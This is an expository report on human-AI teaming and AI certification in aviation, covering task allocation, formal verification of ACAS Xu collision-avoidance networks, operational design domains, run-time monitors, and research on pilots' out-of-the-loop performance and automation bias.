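*Adaptive allocation* changes the division of tasks according to workload or other circumstances. William Rouse, an engineer who helped develop the idea, asked why a task should always belong to one party when either could do it acceptably. The US Defense Science Board reached a similar view in 2012. In a passage quoted by the SafeTeam Consortium, it describes a mission as a changing set of functions, each of which may be allocated differently at a given time.

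Bainbridge reports an early test of the idea by Chu and Rouse (1979). In their experiment, the computer took over decisions when the operator had one other task waiting and was controlling the vehicle by hand, or had three waiting and the autopilot was on. The rule accounted for how busy the operator was, but it relied on a queue that the computer could count. A pilot who is silently working out why two instruments disagree may have no visible queue.

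A change can have several kinds of trigger:

- *A request from the pilot.* The pilot knows why the task is moving, but has to make the request when already busy.
- *A measure of workload.* The system can act without being asked, provided it can estimate workload accurately and in real time.
- *An event or phase of flight.* Passing 10,000 feet is easy to detect and to teach, but says little about how busy a particular crew is.
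- *Agreement between the two.* This is the arrangement at EASA's Level 2B.

A rule that shifts tasks between the human and the AI according to workload is hard to place in EASA's scheme. The designers fix the rule in advance, as they would at Level 2A, but nobody can predict before the flight which tasks will shift or when.

The early experiments that Bainbridge reviews partly support adaptive allocation. Ephrath and Young found that people performed better with manual control when they had one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator, so help was more useful when there was more to do. Sinaiko, however, observed that operators readily let a computer do most of the work when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. People may therefore take tasks back just when a workload rule would assign them to the computer. Ephrath and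 Young also noted that people need time to shift between monitoring and controlling, even when they choose when to switch.

Whatever the trigger, the crew must know which tasks the computer holds and how it is handling them, as Enstrom and Rouse pointed out in 1977. A change on a display can be easy to miss. *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) assesses an assistant that suggests the order in which aircraft should use a runway. When the order changed, arrows appeared on the controller's electronic flight strips, and some participants in the first validation exercise missed them. The controllers kept their own tasks throughout, so a missed arrow was less serious than a missed change in the division of tasks would be.

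When pilots hand over the controls, one says that the other has control, and the other confirms it aloud. A machine could require the same confirmation before giving up a task, but each confirmation would add to the workload that the change was meant to reduce. Kirwan and colleagues also found that a controller coming on shift would need a short briefing about the assistant. An adaptive system would make that briefing longer, because the incoming controller would have to learn the current division of tasks as well as the traffic.

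### Designing around interdependence

Dekker and Woods propose asking how to make people and automation "get along together" before asking who does what. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name two properties designers should build in from the start. *Observability* means that people can see what the machine is doing and will do next. *Directability* means they can easily redirect it when they see a need to intervene.

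*Coactive design*, a method that Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed for people working with robots and software, adds *predictability* and applies all three in both directions between people and machines. According to the SafeTeam Consortium, designers first break down the work and identify who could perform or assist with each part. They then ask who needs to observe, predict or direct whom, choose mechanisms that make this possible, and check whether each mechanism disrupts another relationship.

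For the approach assistant, observability might mean showing that excess speed caused the warning. Predictability might mean displaying how much time remains before the assistant will recommend a go-around. A pilot could direct the assistant by entering the controller's speed request, and the assistant would need a way to detect that the crew had already begun to slow down. Coactive design also covers help that is useful but not essential, such as delaying a minor message while a pilot is talking on the radio. The main task could be divided the same way throughout.

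Some evidence supports making the machine's intentions visible. The consortium cites an experiment by Le Goff and colleagues (2018) in which messages about what an automated system would do next improved people's sense of control and their acceptance of the system. People can feel in control when they are not, though, and a convincing display could increase trust in an untrustworthy system. Coactive design also takes a lot of work, since it starts with a formal task analysis, and its results can go out of date as people find new ways of using the system or take on more duties.

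Much of this research has had to rely on simulators and prototypes. In January 2025, *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* reported that no AI-based system in civil aviation could autonomously share tasks with people, negotiate, change priorities and act on its own initiative.

### In defence of fixed allocation

A fixed division is easier to predict and to train for. If a crew must practise six failures, a fixed division requires six simulator exercises. If three tasks can each move between pilot and machine, there are eight possible divisions, and practising every failure in every division takes 48 exercises. Instructors could leave out the unlikely combinations, but a crew might then meet one for the first time in an emergency.

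Moving tasks between pilot and machine also makes certification harder, and the rule for moving them can cause a task to switch back and forth repeatedly. If the machine takes a task whenever the pilot's workload exceeds a limit, the workload falls, the machine returns the task, and the workload rises again. Designers can prevent this by setting a lower workload limit for returning a task than for taking it, or by requiring a minimum interval between changes. They would then have to show an examiner that these settings work for both fast and slow pilots.

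De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list on other grounds. They judge it by criteria for scientific theories, such as simplicity, plausibility and how widely it applies, and think it does well. It covers mental as well as physical functions, and designers can use it without special training. Its central idea, that engineers should automate a function when a machine does it better, also still applies when technology changes, even if individual entries become outdated. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* similarly suggests updating the list for AI, with a category for work that people do best with AI's help.

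This defence is compatible with much of the criticism. Dekker and Woods address what happens after a function moves, whereas the list helps designers decide which functions to consider moving. The list is a poor guide to workload or teamwork, but a designer who ignored relative performance could arrange good teamwork with a machine that does its task badly.

Some fixed allocations have also worked well. The SafeTeam Consortium credits ground proximity warning systems, which alert crews that they are about to hit terrain, with a dramatic reduction in such accidents since the United States required them in 1974. Although these systems have a fixed job, they still create new tasks for crews, who must practise the escape manoeuvre and deal with false alarms, but the benefit has been worth the extra work. The critics are right that automation changes the tasks around it, but the change may be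 small or easily managed, and designers have to examine each function to find out.

### The SafeTeam method

The SafeTeam Consortium offers designers a method that requires no specialist knowledge of human factors. It keeps an explicit allocation of tasks but adds steps for finding out how that allocation affects the rest of the work.

Designers begin with the current system. They use *hierarchical task analysis* to divide each goal into smaller tasks and record the order in which people and machines perform them. They give each person or machine a colour and label each task with one of the four stages from Parasuraman and his colleagues. Interviews and observation help show how people do the work in practice.

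The team then redraws the diagram with the proposed automation. It discusses how workload would change, whether the remaining human work would be monotonous, and whether removing one task would also remove information useful for another. For example, if pilots no longer work out whether an approach will be stable, they may know less about the aircraft's energy when they have to take over. The consortium supplies seven design principles for this step, including shared goals, directability and a suitable mental workload. The team transfers the tasks to a table and marks which are new, which have been reassigned, and which depend on new or reassigned tasks.

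In the risk assessment, the team works through questions for each type of task. For information gathering, it asks what would happen if the data were late or wrong. For decisions, it asks when a person might need to override the machine and whether there is a procedure for that. The team records each risk beside a possible remedy. If no remedy is adequate, it returns to the diagram and tries another allocation.

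The method is much better suited to fixed allocations than to adaptive ones. The consortium says that designers may need several versions of the diagram to represent adaptive automation, and that three movable tasks could require eight versions. The method also depends on the team thinking of the right risks. The consortium aims for about 80% of the benefit of fuller methods with 20% of the effort, but it took those figures from a rule of thumb rather than measuring them. It developed the method alongside two of its own projects, the approach assistant and an assistant for en-route air traffic controllers, and in September 2023 described the final version as "still untested".

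## Does a narrow remit make an AI system verifiable?

The drawbacks of a fixed division of tasks would be easier to accept if a narrow remit let engineers prove that a system works. Airborne collision avoidance is a favourable case for testing this idea because the system has one job, needs only a few numbers as input, and has a conventional version that engineers can compare with a learned one.

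### Advice from a table

ACAS X, the intended successor to the TCAS used on today's airliners, selects its advisories using tables that engineers calculate in advance. They model an encounter as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a mathematical description of repeated choices with uncertain outcomes and imperfect sensor data. Solving the model gives each advisory a score in every situation, balancing the risk of collision against needless alerts. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and issues the advisory with the lowest score.

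*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft. It has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the *intruder*), the angle to it, its relative heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system can report that the aircraft is clear of conflict, or advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees a second) or a strong turn (3 degrees a second) to the left or right.

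Tables like this grow quickly. If the designers allow 20 values for each of the distance, the two angles and the two speeds, there are 3.2 million combinations. Nine values for the time and five possible previous advisories bring the total to 144 million. With five four-byte scores per entry, the table would need about 2.9 gigabytes. The real table takes more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics, and ACAS X is also meant to run on equipment already in service.

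A neural network can approximate the table in far less space, but it loses some information. For ACAS Xu, researchers trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of time and previous advisory, which together need less than 3 megabytes. Werner (2025), in *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, reports how often such networks reproduce the table's advisory in two simplified systems. The figure is 94.9% for VCAS, which covers vertical manoeuvres, and 97.9% for HCAS, which covers horizontal ones. Some of the errors may only replace a strong manoeuvre with a weak one, but others could result in a collision.

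A larger network might eliminate the errors, but it would need more memory and computation, and Werner notes that safety-critical avionics often still use single-core processors. Training also involves chance, so a network design that reproduced the whole table once might not do so when trained again.

### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Such testing could not rule out errors in the networks, because a network accepts any value within a range and could give a wrong answer between two tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore used *formal verification*, which means mathematically proving that a statement holds for every input in a given region.

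Each of the 45 networks has 300 *rectified linear units* (ReLUs) in six hidden layers. A unit adds up weighted values from the previous layer and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. Once someone fixes which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard method called simplex can solve those. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex is an extension of simplex that avoids trying them all. To prove that a network never reports "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, for example, it works as follows:

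1. The program writes the network as linear equations, with one on-off condition for each unit.
2. It adds the opposite of the desired property, namely that an intruder is directly ahead and "clear of conflict" has the best score.
3. It searches for values that satisfy the equations, at first letting some units' inputs and outputs disagree.
4. It corrects these disagreements one at a time. If a unit has needed five corrections, the program splits the problem into a case where the unit is on and a case where it is off.
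5. If it finds a consistent set of values, that is a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds throughout the region.

Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, with these results:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
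| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never reports "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| With an intruder close and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | Not given |
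| With large vertical separation after "weak left", it repeats that or reports "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| Three further checks for consistent advice in specific regions | 1 for each | Proved for all | 83 hours |

The completed runs took about ten days in total, not counting those that timed out. On eight simpler problems with a four-hour limit, Reluplex solved all eight, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

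The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may continue to advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. The proof was correct, but the property did not match what the engineers wanted. The violation after "weak left" was a real error. Simulations had also revealed it, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining. Retraining changes the weights, so the earlier proofs for that network would no longer apply.

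Katz and colleagues also looked for places where a small change in the inputs would change the advice. At one of the five points they tested, a change of 0.05 on the network's input scale could alter the advice, but no change of up to 0.025 could. They could prove a similar property for all inputs at once only on small networks.

Even the successful proofs have limits. Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and its safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee a correct result. More importantly, the properties concern only the advice a network gives. Katz and colleagues left for later work whether following that advice avoids a collision.

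The computing times date from 2017, and verification tools have become much faster since. The harder problem is deciding what to prove and how much a proof should count towards approval. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), a final report on US research from September 2021 to September 2024, describes learned collision avoidance as highly promising but finds that the industry is still uncertain how to certify it with confidence.

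### Specifying a narrow system

Engineers need to specify what a system should do and where before they can verify it. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center did this for PYCASX, an experimental collision-avoidance system that combines VCAS and HCAS. They followed EASA's guidance, beginning with the concept of operations.

PYCASX is a last resort for aeroplanes flying en route in European Class C airspace. It locates other aircraft through ADS-B, which broadcasts each aircraft's position, speed and altitude. In one of Werner's scenarios, an aeroplane is flying from Friedrichshafen to Berlin when two others change course towards it. PYCASX advises a descent of at least 1,500 feet a minute to avoid one and a weak left turn to avoid the other. The pilots judge both manoeuvres safe and follow the advice for 20 seconds. The system then reports that they are clear of conflict, and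 they level off and inform the controller.

In the task allocation pattern, PYCASX detects intruders, chooses an advisory and announces it. The pilots decide whether the advisory is safe to follow, carry it out and tell air traffic control. They must also avoid the collision themselves if PYCASX cannot find suitable advice.

Werner and colleagues then divided the system into 14 functions, such as determining an intruder's velocity and displaying an advisory. Only two use machine learning, one to choose a vertical advisory and the other to choose a horizontal one. Conventional software and hardware perform the other 12, and existing aviation standards apply to them.

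A table defines the operational domain (OD). Each row lists a condition, whether the OD includes or excludes it, and any range that applies. The OD includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and traffic densities of up to 0.06 aircraft per square nautical mile, or about 75 aircraft within a 20-nautical-mile radius. It excludes adverse weather, terrain and structures.

The operational design domain (ODD) for each network comes from the OD but is defined in terms of the network's inputs. VCAS needs only the difference in altitude between the aircraft and the intruder, not the aircraft's own altitude. If one climbs at 5,000 feet a minute while the other descends at the same rate, the difference changes by 10,000 feet in 60 seconds, which gives the limit for that input. The table below compares some of the parameters with the data used for the original VCAS networks.

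| Parameter | OD of PYCASX | ODD of VCAS | Data for the original VCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Up to 10,000 ft above or below the intruder | Up to 8,000 ft above or below |
| Vertical rate of each aircraft | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min | −6,000 to 6,000 ft/min |
| Time until loss of separation | Not listed | 0 to 60 s | 0 to 40 s |
| Pilot's reaction time | Not listed | 0 s | Not listed |
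| GPS error | Not listed | None | Not listed |

The original data cover about 53% of the ODD by volume, because they stop at 40 seconds and 8,000 feet (two thirds of the time range multiplied by four fifths of the altitude range). Much of the missing part may be harmless. The gap is wider for HCAS, because the original data contain just one speed for each aircraft, roughly 118 knots for the user's own aircraft and 110 for the intruder, while the ODD runs from 0 to 600 knots. A developer would have to calculate new tables and train new networks before claiming to cover the whole ODD.

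Werner's concept of operations gives pilots five seconds to act on an advisory, but the ODD sets their reaction time at zero. In five seconds, two aircraft flying head-on at 600 knots each would close by about 1.7 nautical miles. Werner and colleagues adopted the zero from earlier research, and it is a reasonable simplification for an experiment. Read literally, though, it means that no human pilot meets the conditions for which the designers intended the networks.

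### How much detail is enough?

MLEAP, the EU project on approving machine learning, defined a much shorter ODD for ACAS Xu. It lists six parameters, each with a range, whereas the ODD for HCAS adds details such as the type of aircraft and how fast it can turn. EASA managed the two-year project, and the work was done by the safety consultancy Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis.

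Those additions can affect the advice. Werner compared the best advisories for an aircraft that turns at the expected rate with those for one that turns at half that rate. Against some intruders, the slower-turning aircraft needs a strong right turn where the other needs only a weak one. Both sets of advisories fit MLEAP's ODD, which does not include turning ability. A monitor that checked only the six listed parameters would not detect the difference.

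Missing units also cause trouble. MLEAP gives a maximum speed of 1,200 without a unit. Werner and colleagues interpret this as feet per minute, or about 12 knots. Elsewhere in his thesis, Werner lists the same figure as feet per second, or about 711 knots, which is much more plausible for an aircraft.

Werner and colleagues also criticise MLEAP's version for omitting distributions, which EASA requires. Their own tables leave the distribution blank for every parameter that varies, because it depends on data they had not collected. Their format also cannot express a limit that depends on another parameter, such as a range of altitudes that applies only under certain flight rules. It can record only the full range of each parameter, so it would permit some combinations the designers meant to exclude. Even with inputs this simple, the case supports MLEAP's finding that judging completeness takes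 extensive expert work.

Werner and colleagues took 11 requirements from EASA's guidance and met eight fully and three in part. They say their framework is not enough for a complete assurance case (the structured argument and evidence that a system is safe) because it covers only some of EASA's objectives. They did not collect the data or carry out the later steps of learning assurance.

### Correcting the network's errors

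The compression errors have a simpler remedy than formal proof. In the *safety net*, a small table stores the right answer wherever the network gets it wrong. Developers train the network and run every entry of the original table through it. They compare the resulting advisories with the originals and save each mismatch. In flight, the system then takes these steps:

1. It calculates the inputs from the positions and movements of the two aircraft.
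2. It rounds them to the nearest entry in the original table.
3. It checks whether the small table contains that entry.
4. If so, it uses the stored scores. If not, it uses the network's.
5. It issues the advisory with the lowest score.

The method works because rounding limits the network to inputs for which the developers have already compared its answers with the original table. Otherwise, the network could receive an input between two entries, where nobody had checked its answer. A computer checking 10,000 entries a second would finish the hypothetical table of 144 million entries in four hours. The check must use the version of the network that runs on the aircraft.

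Katz and colleagues report that a network can sometimes outperform the table because the network's answers vary continuously. Rounding removes that advantage, and the safety net also uses more memory. If 2.1% of a 2-gigabyte table needed correction, the stored entries would take at least 42 megabytes, many times the size of the networks. Designers would have to choose between a larger network and a longer list of exceptions.

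The safety net can guarantee that the system gives the same advice as the table, but not that the table is right. The table depends on assumptions about how quickly pilots react and aircraft turn. The safety net also limits machine learning to compression, which suits problems that engineers have already solved by other means, but people usually use machine learning for problems they have not solved.

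### A monitor that limits the damage

If nobody can check every answer in advance, designers can limit the effect of a wrong one. In *run-time assurance*, a monitor tracks the learned component during operation and switches to a simpler fallback when a measured quantity crosses a limit. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, describes this approach for aircraft functions that are too complex to verify by ordinary methods.

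Suppose a learned system steers an aircraft along a taxiway at 10 metres a second, using a camera. Its wheels will leave the pavement if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centreline. The design could work like this:

1. *The monitored limit.* A separate position sensor, accurate to within a metre, measures the distance from the centreline. The designers have to set the limit so that the aircraft can still stop in time.
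2. *The switch.* Conventional software compares the measurement with the limit many times a second. When the aircraft crosses the limit, the software disconnects the learned system within one second, during which the aircraft travels 10 metres.
3. *The fallback.* The brakes slow the aircraft at 2 metres per second squared, and it stops after another 25 metres.

If the aircraft is heading 5 degrees away from the centreline and does not straighten, it drifts about 3 metres further during those 35 metres. The limit is therefore 4 metres, which is 8 metres minus that drift and the metre of sensor error. Engineers can verify this argument without knowing anything about the network, and it remains valid after retraining.

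But this assumes a heading error of no more than 5 degrees. At 10 degrees the aircraft would drift about 6 metres and could leave the pavement, so the monitor must check the heading as well. The monitor would also miss a parked vehicle on the centreline or a correctly steered aircraft on the wrong taxiway, since the aircraft stays within 4 metres of a centreline in both cases. If the camera system and the monitor use the same position sensor, one fault could give both the network and the monitor a wrong position.

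The OD of PYCASX requires every intruder to broadcast its position by ADS-B. A monitor could check that the receiver works and that the reported speeds are within range, but it could not detect an aircraft that broadcasts nothing. To detect that such an aircraft had taken the system outside its OD, the monitor would need another way of finding aircraft, such as radar or a camera. Unlike the safety net, run-time assurance therefore protects only against dangers that somebody has thought of and can measure.

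### Why a runway is harder than an intruder

EASA's Issue 02 also includes a use case for visual landing guidance, based on work with the Swiss company Daedalean. A neural network locates the runway in images from a forward-facing camera, so that the system can show the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. In the ordinary sense, this remit is as narrow as that of ACAS X, since the system does one job in one phase of flight.

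A network that finds runways in camera images is much harder to verify than a collision-avoidance network, which receives a few numbers whose meaning engineers know. The number of possible grayscale images with one million pixels and 256 shades has about 2.4 million digits. Few of those images show anything recognizable, but nobody can write a formula that picks out the ones that contain a runway. Without that formula, engineers cannot use a tool like Reluplex to prove that the network finds every runway. They can use it to prove that small changes to a particular image would not change the answer, which would be useful but is little evidence that the network will work at another airport. They also have no original table to check the network against, as they do for collision avoidance.

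The domain is also hard to describe in terms of the network's input. A pilot would define an approach by its angle and distance, but the camera records where the runway appears in the frame and how large it looks. Werner explains that developers have to translate between the two. They must also allow for blur and noise, which can make a network less accurate, and for fog and rain.

Things outside the listed conditions can also affect how a network performs. A network trained without pictures of highways might mistake one for a runway, so Werner recommends looking for such "false-positive" features when defining the ODD. He sorts other features into those the network needs, those that help it and those that make no difference. But developers often cannot tell which features a network relies on. It may have learned to recognise a runway by the painted numbers at its end, or by the grass on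 either side. Snow could cover both while the weather, light and approach angle stayed within their declared limits.

Designers could narrow the remit to a few surveyed airports in clear daylight. This would make the data easier to collect and let the system compare its camera-based estimate with a stored runway position. Designers would still lack an exact test of whether an image lies within the domain, because new paint, shadows or construction work could change the scene at any of those airports.

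### Standards and first approvals

Manufacturers still lack an agreed industry standard for this work. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aviation industry, has been developing one since 2019 under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for an FAA meeting in August 2025, gave June 2026 as the target for publication.

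EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still listed the standard as work in progress. Manufacturers will have to wait for some of the accompanying material even after the standard is published. EUROCAE has set a target of June 2027 for a supporting document and an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

EASA can approve a system before then by setting special conditions for it. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said that an AI-based system for detecting traffic might be certified early in 2026. EASA would keep assessing its safety in service. The agency does not appear to have announced the approval since. In July 2026, Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reported that AI already supports many airline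 operations, but still treated certifying it for safety-critical roles as an unsolved problem.

A traffic detector would be an informative first case. If pilots use it only to supplement their own lookout, a missed aircraft leaves them no worse off than they would be without the detector, provided they keep looking out of the window. Approving it for that use would show that a learned component can pass certification when its failures have limited effects. The approval would be weak evidence about a detector that fed an automatic avoidance system, because a missed aircraft could then lead to a collision.

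### From one function to several

The contrast between the intruder and runway examples suggests that a narrow function is not enough to make a system verifiable, and that verification depends more directly on other conditions. Engineers can check the compressed collision tables thoroughly because the inputs are few, rounding makes them finite, and an exact reference exists. Narrowing a remit helps when it brings a system closer to those conditions. Removing a function may help very little if the system still relies on a camera to interpret open-ended scenery.

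None of these studies tested a wide system, so they cannot show that one would be impossible to verify. A system made of many small functions, each as tractable as a collision table, might pass every individual check, but those checks would not cover how the functions interact. PYCASX already has this problem on a small scale because it works out its advice for one intruder at a time. Nine vertical advisories and five horizontal ones give 45 possible pairs for each intruder, so three intruders could produce 91,125 combinations. Conventional software has to choose among them, and if the advice conflicts, PYCASX shows the pilots which intruders are involved but does not tell them what to do.

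PYCASX avoids another interaction by excluding terrain, which it leaves to the ground proximity warning system. The concept of operations assumes that Class C airspace contains no terrain, but the OD starts at 10,000 feet and covers every latitude and longitude, so it includes the summit of Mont Blanc at about 15,800 feet. Near a summit like that, a collision-avoidance system could advise a descent while the terrain warning called for a climb, and each could meet its own specification.

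Neither a formal proof about the network nor a perfect match with the original table would reveal that conflict. Somebody has to decide which warning takes priority, make that priority a requirement and test it in encounters where both apply. A whole-flight system with ten such functions would have 45 pairs to examine this way, plus the cases where three or more functions act at once.

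## Can people perform the tasks left to them?

A narrow system leaves people to do everything outside its remit, including noticing when conditions are no longer those it was designed for and no monitor has detected the change. Bainbridge doubted that people could supervise a machine in this way. Researchers have tested whether they can by making automation fail in simulators and measuring how people respond.

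A person who has stopped taking an active part in a task is said to be *out of the loop*. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews laboratory work by Wickens and Kessel in which people who had not been controlling a system reacted more slowly and less accurately than those still in control. The usual explanation is a loss of *situation awareness*, the knowledge of what is happening, what it implies and what is likely to happen next.

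### Taking over when automation fails

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. They varied how much control their student participants kept, then made the expert system fail. Participants with poor situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and those who had kept more control lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was a shift from active to passive processing, because people remember less about a decision they only watched.

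Participants in that study only had to navigate. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) used a busier task. Its 204 participants, all students at the University of Western Australia, worked as air traffic controllers in a simulator. They accepted aircraft into a sector, handed them off as they left, and looked for *conflicts*, pairs of aircraft that would come within 5 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically.

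Half the students had automation that highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude. They had to judge which pairs would conflict and intervene themselves. The other half had automation that found conflicts and resolved them by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Everyone practised by hand for 30 minutes before three half-hour scenarios with the automation. The scenarios contained 30 conflicts, and the automation missed six of them without warning.

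Students with the more powerful automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it missed (Cohen's *d* = 0.46). Two aircraft flying head-on at 510 knots each would close by about 3.4 nautical miles in that time. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved, and the students who made their own decisions raised more false alarms about aircraft that would have passed safely (*d* = 0.63).

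The higher degree of automation therefore slowed people down but did not measurably stop them from intervening. A controller who spots a conflict several minutes ahead has time to absorb a 12-second delay, but the same delay would be too long for a pilot at decision height, seconds from touchdown. The automation also failed about every 15 minutes, far more often than certified equipment would, so the students had more reason to watch it closely than a pilot has to watch an autopilot.

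Keeping one decision may help people pay attention to their other work. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots tracked a course, monitored a display and attacked targets, with automation available only for the targeting. Partial automation found and identified each target but left the pilot to decide whether to release the weapon, while full automation also made that decision. Pilots responded faster on the monitoring task under partial automation, even though full automation left them with less to do. This result concerns attention to a separate task, so it is only indirect evidence about recovering from a failure.

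### Combining 18 experiments

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues use the name "lumberjack effect" for the general pattern that systems with a higher degree of automation (DOA) fail more severely, just as taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation increases when a machine handles later stages of a function, in the four-stage scheme of Parasuraman and his colleagues, or does more of the work within a stage.

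Three of them had tested the pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. Tau is +1 if the measure rises at every step up in automation, −1 if it falls at every step, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

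| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | Results of individual experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | 12 positive, 3 showed no relationship, 1 negative |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 | 5 negative, 3 showed little or no relationship, 1 positive |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 6 negative, 4 showed no relationship, 2 positive |
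| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 negative, 4 showed no relationship, 2 positive |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and to hurt when it failed. The benefit was more consistent than the harm, and the result for workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. These correlations measure how often the results went in the same direction, not how large the effects were, so an average of −0.34 could represent a delay of half a second or half a minute.

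The pattern was much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only supplied information with automation that also helped choose an action. The correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. These results are the basis for the common recommendation to keep people involved in choosing actions if they may have to take over. However, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, and researchers who worked on the meta-analysis had carried out both. The −0.90 correlation is therefore weak evidence for a design rule, though it justifies further experiments.

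If the boundary is real, it falls within EASA's Level 1, between 1A and 1B, rather than between Levels 1 and 2. A controller might recover less well when a Level 1B list of suggested headings fails than when a Level 1A prediction fails. EASA's levels may therefore understate the change between 1A and 1B.

Some results go against the general pattern. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, found that more automation tended to go with better situation awareness and higher workload. As with the approach assistant, doing less by hand does not guarantee a lower workload.

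### Professionals in realistic simulators

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students with a few hours' training at most. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), argue that the results do not carry over to complex workplaces. They looked separately at the four experiments whose participants were not students:

- En-route air traffic controllers, in work by Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), showed no significant effect on any of the six measures in the meta-analysis.
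- Airline pilots in a full simulator, tested by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), performed better with more automation while it worked.
- Military personnel routing unmanned aircraft, in a study by Calhoun and colleagues (2009), tended to perform worse with more automation even while it worked.
- Active-duty military personnel controlling several unmanned aircraft, tested by Cummings and Mitchell (2007), showed no effect on normal performance or situation awareness.

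These results are too mixed to support a general prediction about professionals. They also do not rule out the lumberjack effect, because the meta-analysis recorded a zero whenever a difference was not statistically significant, and an experiment with few participants can miss a real difference.

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) then tested licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. A computer helped crews run test procedures on a pressure relief system, in four arrangements ranging from manual to highly automated. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation coped no worse than the others and scored higher for situation awareness.

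Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong failure. The valve broke, but the automated procedure system kept working, so nobody had to take over from it. They also criticised the measure of awareness, which assessed whether operators knew which plant readings mattered but not whether they knew the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have been too small to detect a difference. The operators also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased.

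The objection about the valve limits what the experiment can show about takeover, but the result is still relevant to aviation. Many emergencies, such as an engine failure with the autopilot engaged, begin with a fault in the aircraft while the automation keeps working. Wickens and colleagues accept that more automation may well help in these cases, and they regard the lumberjack effect in real workplaces as an open question. Accidents such as Air France 447, in which the crew struggled after the autopilot disconnected, show that professionals can have trouble taking over, but not how the degree of automation affects their chances of doing so successfully.

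Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether a single scale can describe the automation on a flight deck. They quote a 2013 FAA report about airlines that wrote rigid levels of automation into their policies. Some later abandoned the levels, because pilots use the autopilot, automatic thrust and other features in combinations that can't be ranked from low to high. An experiment that compares "low" with "high" automation may therefore not match any choice a crew makes.

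### Complacency and automation bias

People show *complacency* when they monitor a machine less because they trust it too much, and *automation bias* when they give its advice too much weight in a decision. Automation bias can lead a pilot to make an error of omission, such as continuing an unstable approach because the assistant gave no warning, or an error of commission, such as going around on a false warning that the instruments contradict.

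Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on automation complacency and automation bias and treated them as overlapping effects of how people direct their attention. Someone with several tasks looks less often at the one that a machine seems to be handling well. They reported both problems in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency.

Paying less attention to a reliable machine is often sensible. If an assistant makes one serious error in 10,000 approaches, a pilot who checks every prediction might find one error in a career, and the checks take time from other work. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes the resulting "automation conundrum", in which the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a problem and intervene effectively. A record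 of safe flights with the system is therefore weak evidence that a pilot is ready to take over from it.

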